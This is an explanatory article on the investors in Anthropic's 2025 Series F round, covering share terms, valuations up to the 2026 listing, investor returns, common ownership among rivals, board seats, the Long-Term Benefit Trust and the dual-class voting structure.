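# Crossover and institutional investors in Anthropic's 2025 Series F

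## The Series F round and the kinds of investor in it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. Its main product is Claude, a family of language models that it sells as a chatbot, a programming tool and a service that other firms build into their own software. Former OpenAI researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded the company in 2021 and, according to VentureBeat, presented it as a more safety-minded rival to OpenAI.

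Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator before listing, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose stated in its charter, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of financially disinterested trustees, generally has the power to elect most of the board. Investors in Anthropic were therefore buying shares in a company whose directors could lawfully accept a lower return to serve that purpose or the interests of others.

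### The terms of September 2025

On 2 September 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion in a Series F, the sixth lettered sale of shares in a private company. ICONIQ, a Californian investment firm, led the round, and the fund manager Fidelity Management & Research and Lightspeed Venture Partners co-led it. Anthropic named nineteen other "significant investors" and said it would spend the money on capacity to serve business customers, safety research and expansion abroad.

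The commercial case rested on growth. Anthropic said its run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion in August. It also reported more than 300,000 business customers. Claude Code, its programming tool, reached a run rate of over $500 million within about three months of its full launch. Investors paid a price that valued the company at up to 37 times its annualized sales.

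The Series F investors bought preferred stock. Holders of preferred stock in a private company are usually paid before common shareholders if the company is sold or wound up, and their shares normally convert to common stock when the company goes public. Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares, lists the terms on its *Anthropic stock* page. Most of the Series F shares cost $140.97 each. Each carried a claim to its purchase price ahead of the common shareholders (a "1x liquidation preference") and converted into one common share. The preference was "non-participating", so a holder had to choose between taking the purchase price back and converting to share in the proceeds. The 6% dividend was non-cumulative, so if the company didn't declare a dividend one year, it didn't owe holders that dividend later.

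If a buyer had paid $100 billion for the whole company soon after the round, an equal split would have come to about $77 a share, and a Series F holder would have done better to claim the $140.97 preference. At $300 billion, an equal split would have come to about $231 a share, and the holder would have converted to common stock. The preference therefore protected Series F investors against a fall in value without giving them anything extra if the company prospered. It did not put them ahead of holders of Anthropic's other preferred stock, because all the series rank equally, according to Forge.

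The $183 billion is a post-money valuation, the price of one new share multiplied by all the shares counted after the round. It includes the cash just raised, and by the same measure the company was worth $170 billion before the deal. The calculation also prices every share as if it had the new shares' protection against losses, which common shares lack. This overstates the total somewhat, though probably not by much, because the protection would have paid out only if Anthropic had lost value.

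The $183 billion valuation includes the $13 billion raised, so the round's investors bought 13/183 of the company, or about 7.1%. Split evenly among the twenty-two named investors, that would have been about a third of one percent each.

Forge records 89.2 million Series F shares at $140.97 and another 20.1 million at $20.93. Together they make up about 8.4% of the roughly 1.3 billion shares that the valuation implies, while the full-price shares alone make up 6.9%. Forge does not explain the lower price. It also appears in Series E, G and H, which would make sense if earlier lenders to Anthropic were converting convertible notes (loans repayable in shares) into stock at a price fixed long before. If so, 6.9% is the better figure for the stake bought with new money.

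### Telling crossover investors from the rest

A crossover investor is a firm that mainly buys listed shares but also invests in private companies, usually at a late stage and often expecting a listing. It plans to hold or sell its shares once the company is public. Crossover investors are easiest to recognise by whose money they invest, when they have to return it, and what they want from the company in exchange.

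Savers can withdraw their money from a mutual fund on any business day, so the manager has to put a value (a "mark") on private holdings even though they have no market price. US rules also stop a mutual fund from buying more hard-to-sell assets once they reach 15% of its net assets. Hedge funds take money from institutions and rich individuals, who can usually withdraw it at set intervals after giving notice. Their managers often keep private shares in separate pools with longer terms. Both kinds of manager mainly want the share price to rise.

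A venture firm, by contrast, invests from a fund with a fixed term, typically about ten years, raised from investors such as pension plans and endowments. It buys into young companies, many of which fail, and relies on a few very large successes. In growth equity, private-equity firms buy minority stakes in established, fast-growing companies. These investments also come mostly from fixed-term funds, but fewer fail and the gains are more modest. Both kinds of firm must eventually sell their shares or hand them to their own backers, and if the company is too large for most buyers, that means a stock market listing.

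If only time limits mattered, crossover investors such as mutual funds would seem to have less reason than venture funds to want a quick listing. A mutual fund has no closing date and can hold the same share for decades, before and after a listing, whereas a venture fund cannot. But a mutual fund can hold only a limited amount of hard-to-sell assets. A private holding that multiplies in value takes up more and more of that allowance, and a listing frees it.

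Unlike the others, strategic investors are operating companies that invest their own cash, with no date for returning it, and they want business as well as profit. Amazon is the standard example at Anthropic. According to a Chinese newswire report, 财联社's *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026), Amazon initially committed $1.25 billion in 2023 as part of a planned $4 billion. In exchange, Anthropic made Amazon's cloud its main provider for key workloads and offered Claude to Amazon's cloud customers. By the time it listed, Anthropic had promised to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over the coming years, and Google, another large shareholder, at least $121.3 billion.

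Anthropic named no cloud or chip company among its Series F investors. It named strategic investors in the other three rounds of 2025 and 2026: Cisco and Salesforce in Series E, Microsoft and NVIDIA in Series G, and Amazon and three memory-chip makers in Series H. Anthropic's list covers only "significant" investors, so a strategic investor may have bought a small stake in Series F. On the public record, though, the round was purely financial, which makes it a fairly useful case for studying how financial investors in particular affect a company.

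### The named investors by kind

Bellan (2025), in *Anthropic raises $13B Series F at $183B valuation*, described the backers as institutional investors, venture capitalists, sovereign wealth funds, private equity firms and asset managers. The table sorts all twenty-two into narrower categories.

| Kind | Named investors | Whose money, and when it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual-fund and other long-only managers | Fidelity Management & Research; T. Rowe Price Associates; T. Rowe Price Investment Management; affiliated funds of BlackRock; Baillie Gifford; WCM Investment Management | Savers and institutions; often on any business day |
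| Hedge funds that also buy private shares | Coatue; D1 Capital Partners; Altimeter; XN | Institutions and wealthy individuals; at intervals, after notice |
| Private-equity and growth firms | Blackstone; TPG; General Atlantic; Insight Partners; Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives | Mostly institutions; usually at the end of a fixed term |
| Venture firms | Lightspeed; General Catalyst | Mostly institutions; usually at the end of a fixed term |
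| Pension and sovereign funds | Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan; GIC (Singapore); Qatar Investment Authority | Pension members or a state; no outside investor can withdraw |
| Trading firm | Jane Street | Its own capital; no return date |
| Wealth manager with growth funds | ICONIQ | Wealthy families and institutions; depends on the pool |

"Long-only" managers buy shares they hope will rise and do not bet on falling prices, as hedge funds may. Ten of the twenty-two, those in the first two rows, are crossover investors in the strict sense. Anthropic did not publish how much each one paid, so this count does not show their share of the money raised.

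Some of these classifications are matters of judgement. "Affiliated funds of BlackRock" could mean mutual funds or private ones, since BlackRock runs both. Baillie Gifford manages investment trusts as well as ordinary funds. Shareholders leave a trust by selling their shares to other investors, so the manager does not have to sell the trust's holdings to pay them.

ICONIQ, which led the round, is harder to classify. It advises rich families, many of them technology founders, and advisers to such clients routinely buy listed shares, so that side of its business could qualify it as a crossover investor. But it also runs growth funds, and its investment in Anthropic looks like growth equity, which consists of large minority stakes in established private companies. 金融界's *造富盛宴临近兑现* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ICONIQ first invested in Anthropic at the $183 billion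 valuation and later made it the largest deal in the firm's history. Anthropic did not disclose which of ICONIQ's pools of money bought the shares, so calling it a growth investor backed by family money is a best guess.

Lightspeed is hard to classify for the opposite reason. It is a venture firm, yet it led Series E at $61.5 billion and co-led Series F six months later at three times that valuation, long after the stage at which venture firms traditionally buy. Buying late does not make it a crossover investor in any useful sense. It still invests in private companies, and its backers still expect their money at the end of a fund's term, so "late-stage venture" describes it well enough.

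GIC fits one part of the definition of a crossover investor but not the other. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) describes it as Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. It buys both listed and private companies, as crossover investors do, and GIC (2026) presented its purchases in Series F and Series G as an example of its "lifecycle investment approach". But its funding is different, because no saver can ask for money back and GIC can wait as long as it likes. Funding seems the better guide to who might press a company to list, so the table classifies GIC by its funding. Jane Street has its own row for the same reason, since it deals mainly in listed securities but does so as a trader with its own capital.

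Crossover investors had backed Anthropic before Series F. Anthropic had already named Fidelity and D1 among the buyers in Series E, along with Lightspeed, General Catalyst and Jane Street. The September round brought in many more crossover investors, and seventeen of the twenty-two appear again in Anthropic's (2026) February list for Series G. By Series H, in May, the hedge funds had taken leading roles. Anthropic (2026) named Altimeter as one of four leaders, and Coatue, D1 and XN among the co-leaders.

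### Valuations from Series E to the listing

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025) dates Series E to 3 March 2025. The amounts and valuations for the four private rounds come from Anthropic's announcements, and the share prices come from Forge. Anthropic (2026) announced the listing price of $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Two days after the pricing, Anthropic (2026) reported the final sums raised. The $1.5 trillion valuation at that price comes from Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026).

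Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), so the table divides the older prices by ten to make them comparable with the $83.

| Date | Event | Raised | Valuation | Price per share, adjusted for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2025 | Series E | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $5.61 |
| 2 September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | $14.10 |
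| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | $25.91 |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | $58.90 |
| 18 November 2026 | Listing (date of pricing) | $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion in a private sale to strategic investors | $1.5 trillion | $83.00 |

The last valuation, $1.5 trillion, is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. It counts shares that options and other rights could create as well as those already issued. 财联社 reported that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6% of the company after the listing, which implies about 13.3 billion issued shares, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. The fully diluted figure is still the right one to compare with the earlier rounds. The Series H valuation implies 16.4 billion shares after the split, and adding the shares Anthropic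 sold at the listing brings the total close to the 18 billion used in the $1.5 trillion valuation.

From Series F to the listing, Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold, but its share price rose only about sixfold because each funding round added new shares. Revenue grew faster than either through the private rounds. Anthropic put its run-rate revenue at $14 billion in February 2026 and at over $47 billion in May, so the ratio of valuation to annual revenue fell from as much as 37 in Series F to about 27 in Series G and about 20 in Series H.

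## How much the investors owned and what their stakes became worth

Investors paid $12.58 billion for the full-price Series F shares, according to Forge, and got 6.9% of Anthropic. By the time of the listing, the company had issued enough new shares to reduce that stake to about 4.9% on a fully diluted basis, but it was worth about $74 billion on paper at $83 a share.

An investor's percentage also depends on whether the total is issued shares or fully diluted shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives about 13.2 billion issued shares and 18.1 billion fully diluted, both taken from the final prospectus, which Anthropic filed after setting the price. At $83 a share, 1% of Anthropic was worth about $11 billion on the first count and $15 billion on the second. Press reports about investors' stakes are not always clear about which count they use.

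### The return on a Series F share

What a Series F investor gained depends only on the price of a share, which went from $14.10 to $83, or 5.9 times. The fully diluted valuation rose 8.2 times, but part of that rise belonged to the holders of newer shares. (Dividing the $1.10 trillion value of the issued shares by $183 billion gives 6.0, which is nearly right by luck, because the issued shares at the listing happened to be about as numerous as the fully diluted shares of September 2025.)

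| Round | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Multiple at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Series E | $5.61 | 14.8 |
| Series F | $14.10 | 5.9 |
| Series G | $25.91 | 3.2 |
| Series H | $58.90 | 1.4 |

These multiples do not deduct the fees and profit shares that managers charge their clients. They also changed once trading began, as the shares closed at around $97 on Thursday, their first day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), and at $88.91 on Friday (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). A Series F share was worth 6.9 times its cost at Thursday's close and 6.3 times at Friday's.

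Most of the investors kept buying at higher prices, so their average return was lower than the Series F multiple. GIC (2026) and MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* list at least fourteen of the twenty-two among the Series H buyers.

Notable Capital bought in Series E, where the multiple is 14.8. GIC and Baillie Gifford first bought in Series F, so at the listing price neither can have made more than 5.9 times its money, and both bought more shares later at higher prices. Faisal's *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (2026), which retells a TechCrunch article, puts the paper gains of all three at roughly 15 times what they paid, but that figure fits only Notable. Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), a machine-written summary of the same article, gives the figure for Notable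 alone.

### What individual investors put in

A US prospectus has to list every shareholder with 5% or more of a class of voting shares. No hedge fund or venture firm reached that level at Anthropic, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO*, so the best evidence covers the strategic investors. The final prospectus shows Amazon with 14.6% of the issued shares and Google with 13.4%. Google's 1.77 billion shares are about twice as many as Anthropic sold at full price in all of Series F. The totals below for the financial investors come from journalists' sources.

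| Investor | Paid in, all rounds | Share of the company, fully diluted | Value at $83 | Multiple | Source of the reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICONIQ | Over $6 billion | About 1.6% (calculated) | About $24 billion (calculated) | About 4 | Unnamed people |
| GIC | Over $4.5 billion | About 1% | About $15 billion | About 3.3 | Unnamed people |
| Baillie Gifford | $1.5 billion | About 0.35% if it spent evenly | About $5.3 billion if it spent evenly | About 3.5 if it spent evenly | Press report, source not given |
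| Lightspeed | – | Under 2% | About $25 billion | – | Unnamed people and press reports |

金融界 reported in October that ICONIQ's stake was worth about $17 billion at the Series H valuation of $965 billion. That is about 289 million shares at the Series H price, which would be worth $24 billion at $83 each. Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, puts the stake at more than $26 billion. The higher figure may only reflect a later share price, since the stock traded above $83 in its first days. But it could also come from scaling $17 billion by the rise in valuation from $965 billion to $1.5 trillion, which gives $26 billion but would repeat the error of ignoring new shares.

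The same numbers give a rough estimate of how much of Series F was bought by ICONIQ, which led the round. Suppose ICONIQ paid $6 billion for its 289 million shares and bought them only at the Series F, G and H prices. If it spent the rest of the money in Series G, it put about $1.8 billion into Series F, or 14% of the round. If it spent the rest in Series H, it put in about $3.5 billion, or 27%. The $6 billion and 289 million figures are both rounded, so the true range is wider.

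GIC owned 1% of Anthropic after the listing, according to a person familiar with its finances whom Faisal cites. On the fully diluted count, that stake was worth $15 billion, or 3.3 times the $4.5 billion. On issued shares, it would have been worth $11 billion, or 2.4 times. The fully diluted reading looks more likely, because if GIC had spread its money evenly over its three rounds, it would have bought about 190 million shares, or 1.05% of the fully diluted total. 金融界 reported that in August 2026 GIC also formed a partnership with Anthropic and Macquarie Asset Management to build data centres.

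Lightspeed's figures also point to the fully diluted count. Dina cites a CNBC report that the firm held about $25 billion of stock at the listing price, or about 300 million shares. That is 1.7% of the fully diluted total and 2.3% of the issued shares, so only the fully diluted figure matches the "less than 2%" in other reports. Lightspeed's return was probably well above that of the other three, because it led Series E at $5.61 a share. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* counted at least four venture firms that stood to make ten or more times their money. No investor that started in Series F could have reached that multiple at the listing price.

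Baillie Gifford's return depends on when it invested its $1.5 billion. The table assumes it put equal amounts into Series F, G and H. The stake would have been worth up to $8.8 billion if nearly all the money went into Series F, but as little as $2.1 billion if nearly all of it went into Series H.

Goldman Sachs published the Series F announcement on its asset-management site. The announcement confirms that the firm's growth-equity business took part but does not give the amount invested. Anthropic's announcements list Blackstone, TPG, General Atlantic and Insight as investors, also without amounts. Blackstone and Insight invested again in Series H.

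### How a fund values a share that does not trade

For Fidelity, T. Rowe Price and BlackRock, the evidence comes from fund filings. US mutual funds report the size and value of each holding to the securities regulator on Form N-PORT. Each report covers one fund, so finding a firm's total means adding up many funds, and the sum still leaves out money the firm manages privately. British investment trusts publish holdings in their own reports, and MoneyWeek noted before the listing that several held Anthropic.

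The value in such a report is the fund's own estimate, which US law requires to be a "fair value" determined in good faith. The manager usually starts with the price in the latest funding round, then adjusts it for the company's results and for changes in the share prices of similar listed companies. The manager may also apply a discount because the fund could not sell its shares quickly. Two funds with identical shares can report different values because one may adopt a new round's price on the day of the announcement while another waits for the deal to close, and they may choose different companies for comparison or apply different discounts.

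Amazon and Anthropic valued Amazon's convertible notes differently before the listing. The notes entitle Amazon to a fixed 1.84 billion Anthropic shares. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon carried them at $146.2 billion, or $79.44 a share, while Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion, or $70.91 a share. The listing price was higher than both. Each company had to estimate the price of shares that had no market, and although both had better access to information than most funds have, Amazon's estimate was 12% higher than Anthropic's.

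Some holders change the recorded value of their stake only when a new transaction sets a price, so the value can stay the same for months and then jump. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a quarterly report in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred stock by about $50.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026, because of prices in Anthropic's funding rounds.

A fund that put $10 million into Series F and valued its stake at each new round's price would have reported $18.4 million after Series G, $41.8 million after Series H and $58.9 million at the listing price. Such growth soon uses up a mutual fund's 15% allowance for hard-to-sell assets. If a fund began with 4% of its money in Series F shares and the rest of its portfolio stayed flat, Anthropic alone would have taken up almost all of the allowance by the end of May 2026.

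### The reasons investors gave

The investors who have explained their decisions talked mostly about customers. Chris Emanuel, GIC's head of technology investments, researched Anthropic through 2024 and met its finance chief, Krishna Rao, in early 2025. Rao showed him that better models were bringing in more business customers. According to Faisal, Emanuel told TechCrunch that Claude Code was very new when GIC invested in the Series F, but there were already signs that developers liked it. Lillian Li, who leads Baillie Gifford's US growth investments, studied the company for nearly two years before the firm invested. She cited consistent execution, strong revenue and "compelling gross margins" (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service).

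Divesh Makan, a partner at ICONIQ, came closest to discussing safety. In Anthropic's Series F announcement, Makan said the investment reflected a belief in the leaders' values and "their ability to shape the future of responsible AI". Makan then said business customers had told ICONIQ that Claude was reliable and had "a trustworthy foundation". When GIC announced its Series G investment, it listed "a focus on safety", links with cloud providers and useful products among the things that had made Anthropic a market leader.

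These statements are weak evidence of the investors' motives, because investors quoted in a company's press release are there to praise it, and Emanuel and Li gave their fuller accounts after the investment had paid off. Still, when the investors mention safety, they mostly present it as something that helps sell Claude. An investor who values safety for that reason would support testing that makes the product more dependable, but would have much less reason to support a precaution that customers never notice, such as holding back a profitable model because of a risk to outsiders.

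### Owning shares in several rivals

Some Series F investors had also put money into Anthropic's competitors. Fidelity and Altimeter took part in OpenAI's $6.6 billion round of October 2024. Two months later xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, named Fidelity, BlackRock, Lightspeed and the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $6 billion round. Fidelity and Baillie Gifford had owned shares in SpaceX for years before it became the company behind xAI's Grok models. Fidelity had thus backed Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though these purchases do not show what any firm still held in late 2026. Sequoia, an early backer of OpenAI, invested in Anthropic later, paying $3 billion in 2026 for about 1%, according to 金融界.

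An investor with stakes in several rivals may have less reason to want any one of them to win. Suppose a fund owns 1% of Anthropic and 1% of OpenAI, and Anthropic takes customers worth $1 billion in profit from OpenAI. The fund gains $10 million on one holding and loses $10 million on the other. It does better when the two companies' combined profits rise, for example because they spend less on competing with each other or avoid an accident that would lead to harsh rules for both. By this reasoning, shared owners should care less about who wins a race than owners of Anthropic alone, and be more willing to accept safety costs that fall on every company.

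They should also be more willing to accept high prices. Economists have studied this part of the argument most closely, and they disagree about the evidence. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that shared shareholders raised US air fares by 3% to 7%. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) re-examined the airline data and concluded that common ownership had no such effect.

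The two-company sum also omits several features of AI investing. Stakes are rarely equal, so a fund with far more in Anthropic than in OpenAI still gains when Anthropic wins. Funds run by the same firm have different savers, and a manager whose own fund holds only Anthropic is paid for that fund's results. The market is also growing so fast that both companies can gain by competing for new customers. According to a headline in Paktechstan, which published Faisal's article, SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic, so it earns money from Anthropic's growth.

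Investors may also buy stakes in several rivals because they cannot tell which will succeed. Such an investor can lose no more than its stake in each company that fails, while its gain from a winner has no limit. It might therefore want every company to take bigger risks, the opposite of the calming effect.

Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its funding round not to fund certain rivals, including Anthropic. Altimeter and Fidelity bought shares in Anthropic's Series F eleven months later.

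## What votes and rights the investors had

An investor controls a company to the extent that it can elect directors, block decisions or make directors carry out their duties. While Anthropic was private, the Series F investors had a small say in electing one director, who had limited power to obstruct certain decisions. They lost that say when Anthropic listed, but could then sue the directors far more easily.

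### The board of the private company

When the Series F closed, Anthropic had five directors. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital. The Long-Term Benefit Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. Spark had invested in an earlier round and is not among the twenty-two named Series F investors.

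The board later grew to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October 2026, shortly before the listing. The Amodeis and Razavi still held their seats, and the Trust had the other four. Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan filled three of these, and the fourth had been empty since Kreps resigned in May. No Series F investor had one of its own people on the board. Those with voting preferred stock could vote on Razavi's seat, but they shared that vote with investors from every other round.

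According to loops's description of the charter, the Series F holders have no veto of their own. The charter cannot show whether any of them had a board observer, who attends meetings without voting, because companies usually grant that right in a separate contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investors' rights agreement stayed private until the company filed it with its prospectus in October 2026.

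Razavi once had more power as a director. Under earlier charters, loops found, certain matters listed in a private agreement needed the approval of either the preferred holders' director or 61% of the board. Razavi therefore needed one ally to block a proposal on a board of five, where 61% meant four directors, and two allies on a board of seven, where it meant five. The September 2026 charter dropped this rule. If Razavi withheld approval from certain share issues, such as a new employee option plan, preferred holders gained protection against dilution, which could make the share issue more costly but could not stop it.

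Mutual funds often invest on these terms. In *Mutual Funds as Venture Capitalists?*, Sergey Chernenko, Josh Lerner and Yao Zeng (2021) used company charters to study the terms of funding rounds at US venture-backed companies valued at $1 billion or more. Rounds that included mutual funds gave investors less board representation, but stronger rights to have their shares bought back and stronger rights connected with a listing. They suggest that a fund whose savers can withdraw at any time cares more about getting its money out than about supervising management. The rounds may have differed in other ways, so the study cannot prove that the funds caused the difference. Anthropic fits the finding on boards, since six mutual-fund and other long-only managers bought into Series F and none had a director on Anthropic's board.

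### The Trust's majority and the power to undo it

Anthropic created Class T stock for the Trust at the close of its Series C, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original timetable, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024 and reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that one milestone was $6 billion in total funds raised. Investors' money therefore helped bring forward the date when the Trust, rather than investors and founders, would elect most of the board.

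The Series F investors bought their shares before the Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board. In September 2025, the Trust had chosen two of the five directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an article written partly by a bot from the final prospectus, dates the Trust's right to elect four of seven directors to February 2026. Narasimhan joined the board in April and Kreps left in May, so the directors chosen by the Trust were a majority for only a few weeks. After that, they held three of the six filled seats until at least October, and the chief executive could break a tie.

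Accounts differ on what else the Trust could do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, describes a power to block important decisions. The Harvard forum's article, by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes only a right to advance notice of certain key actions. The two accounts are compatible if the Trust blocks decisions through the directors it elects, which is also how loops understands the notice rule.

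Shareholders, however, could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust itself. Stein-Perlman's 2024 criticism for AI Lab Watch, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, centred on this. Anthropic pointed to the Trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit, but had not published the details. Stein-Perlman argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

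AI Lab Watch found a clause in the charter that required the support of three-quarters of the founders' voting common stock, half of the Series A preferred and three-quarters of the other voting preferred. Support from 85% of all voting stock, excluding the Trust's, would also suffice. Stein-Perlman doubted that this was the provision Anthropic had been describing and suggested that the real one might be in the unpublished trust agreement.

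Investors would have struggled to meet either requirement without the founders' support. One expressly required the founders' votes, and anyone with more than 15% of the voting stock could block the other. By the autumn of 2026, the seven co-founders who later received the controlling share owned roughly 1.7 billion shares, probably close to a fifth of the voting stock, so they could have blocked both if the same thresholds still applied.

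The later charter also showed no override. loops found that it allowed Class T stock to convert into ordinary common stock only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several share classes. Any power to remove an unwilling Trust therefore had to come from the trust agreement. Rijo's list of exhibits shows that Anthropic filed that agreement in October 2026, which addressed the complaint about secrecy that Stein-Perlman had made two years earlier.

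Some people consider a shareholder override a strength. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported on a paper that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School wrote before the new share structure. They understood that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust and remove its directors. Fried argued that this "kill switch" would make the trustees careful, because they would not want to lose their positions, and that they could push the company in a direction but not very far.

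Fried and Reiter rely on two cases in which nobody could easily remove the guardians of a company's mission. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's refused to renew an Israeli licence in 2021, and its parent, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly in part over safety, but Altman returned and the safety-minded directors left. Two cases are thin support for a general rule, and Fried acknowledged that Anthropic's version was untested. The argument also depends on investors using the switch only against reckless trustees, when they could equally use it against trustees who were right about a danger but costly to obey.

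### Five classes of share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure that would give its co-founders 50.1% of the votes, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information. The software company Palantir has a similar arrangement. Existing investors were voting on whether to give up most of their influence. The structure took effect at the listing.

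| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and financial investors, founders | One per share, capped together at 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google and other strategic partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
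| T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The general shareholder vote elects three of the seven directors, and the Trust elects the other four. Preferred holders no longer have a seat of their own. The founders can fill all three general seats without anyone else's support. The Trust can fill only three of its four seats by itself, because Zinner notes that the fourth needs an additional approval.

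If a fund owns 1% of Anthropic's issued stock, all of it Class A, its share of the general vote can be estimated. Amazon and Google own 28% of the stock and have no general vote, so the fund has 1/72, or 1.39%, of the rest. Class A as a whole has 49.9% of the general vote, which gives the fund about 0.7%. But other holders also have Class N shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares into its Public Benefit Fund, and several suppliers bought more at the listing. Leaving those out too raises the fund's vote to between 0.75% and 0.8%. Calculated the same way, all the full-price Series F shares together would have about 5%.

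Issuing new stock cannot take away the founders' voting majority. More Class A shares would divide the same 49.9% of the vote among more owners. More Class N shares would reduce the Class A holders' share of the profits, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) notes, but not their votes. The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, which brings their combined vote to nearly 60% if they vote alike.

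Class A votes therefore decide nothing as long as the founders agree. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, points out that any four of the seven founders can direct the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if Class A holders vote 60 to 40 for a proposal, the whole vote is 60 to 40, and the fund's 1.39% of the Class A stock counts in full. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but that vote would still elect only three directors.

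### Whether founders and employees can overrule the Trust

The founders cannot decide who holds the Trust's board seats in an ordinary vote. According to the cover of Anthropic's registration statement, Class F shares vote on directors "other than the Class T directors", whom the Trust generally has the authority to elect and remove. However, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that the founders could overrule the Trust if the employees sided with them.

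The employees' part would come from Class E stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes this stock as carrying a vote on "specified protections", and The Information's sources had expected it to act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Mowshowitz's conclusion could be consistent with the Trust's election rights if a special procedure let the founders and employees vote together to change the rules that give the Trust its power, even though they could not choose the Trust's directors.

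The cover page is consistent with this, since it limits Class E to "certain limited matters", but it mentions no override. The Trust's authority to elect directors is only "generally" its own, which leaves room for unspecified exceptions. Mowshowitz's conclusion is plausible but unconfirmed. The required majorities matter because a vote that needed nearly all employees would be a remote threat to the Trust, while a simple majority might be possible in a crisis, as when most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after Altman's dismissal.

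According to Fried and Reiter, a supermajority of investors could undo the Trust while the company was private. According to Mowshowitz, founders and staff have held that power since the listing. Employees might use it differently from a fund manager because, although many own stock, their work and reputations are also tied to the company. Rijo reports that employees lose their Class E shares if they join a competitor, so those who leave for a rival in protest also lose their say over the Trust.

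### The right to sue

Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation's directors. Under section 367 of Title 8 of the Delaware Code, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares. For a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2% or shares worth $2 million.

Either ICONIQ or Lightspeed could probably have sued alone in the last months before the listing, though both holdings are estimates from rounded figures. The ownership test in the statute is based on outstanding shares, of which ICONIQ had about 2.2% at the listing and Lightspeed about 2.3%. The same holdings made up a larger percentage before the listing, when there were fewer issued shares, counting each preferred share as the common stock it converted into. Press figures put each firm below 2% of Anthropic, which would seem too little to sue alone, but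 those percentages appear to be fully diluted.

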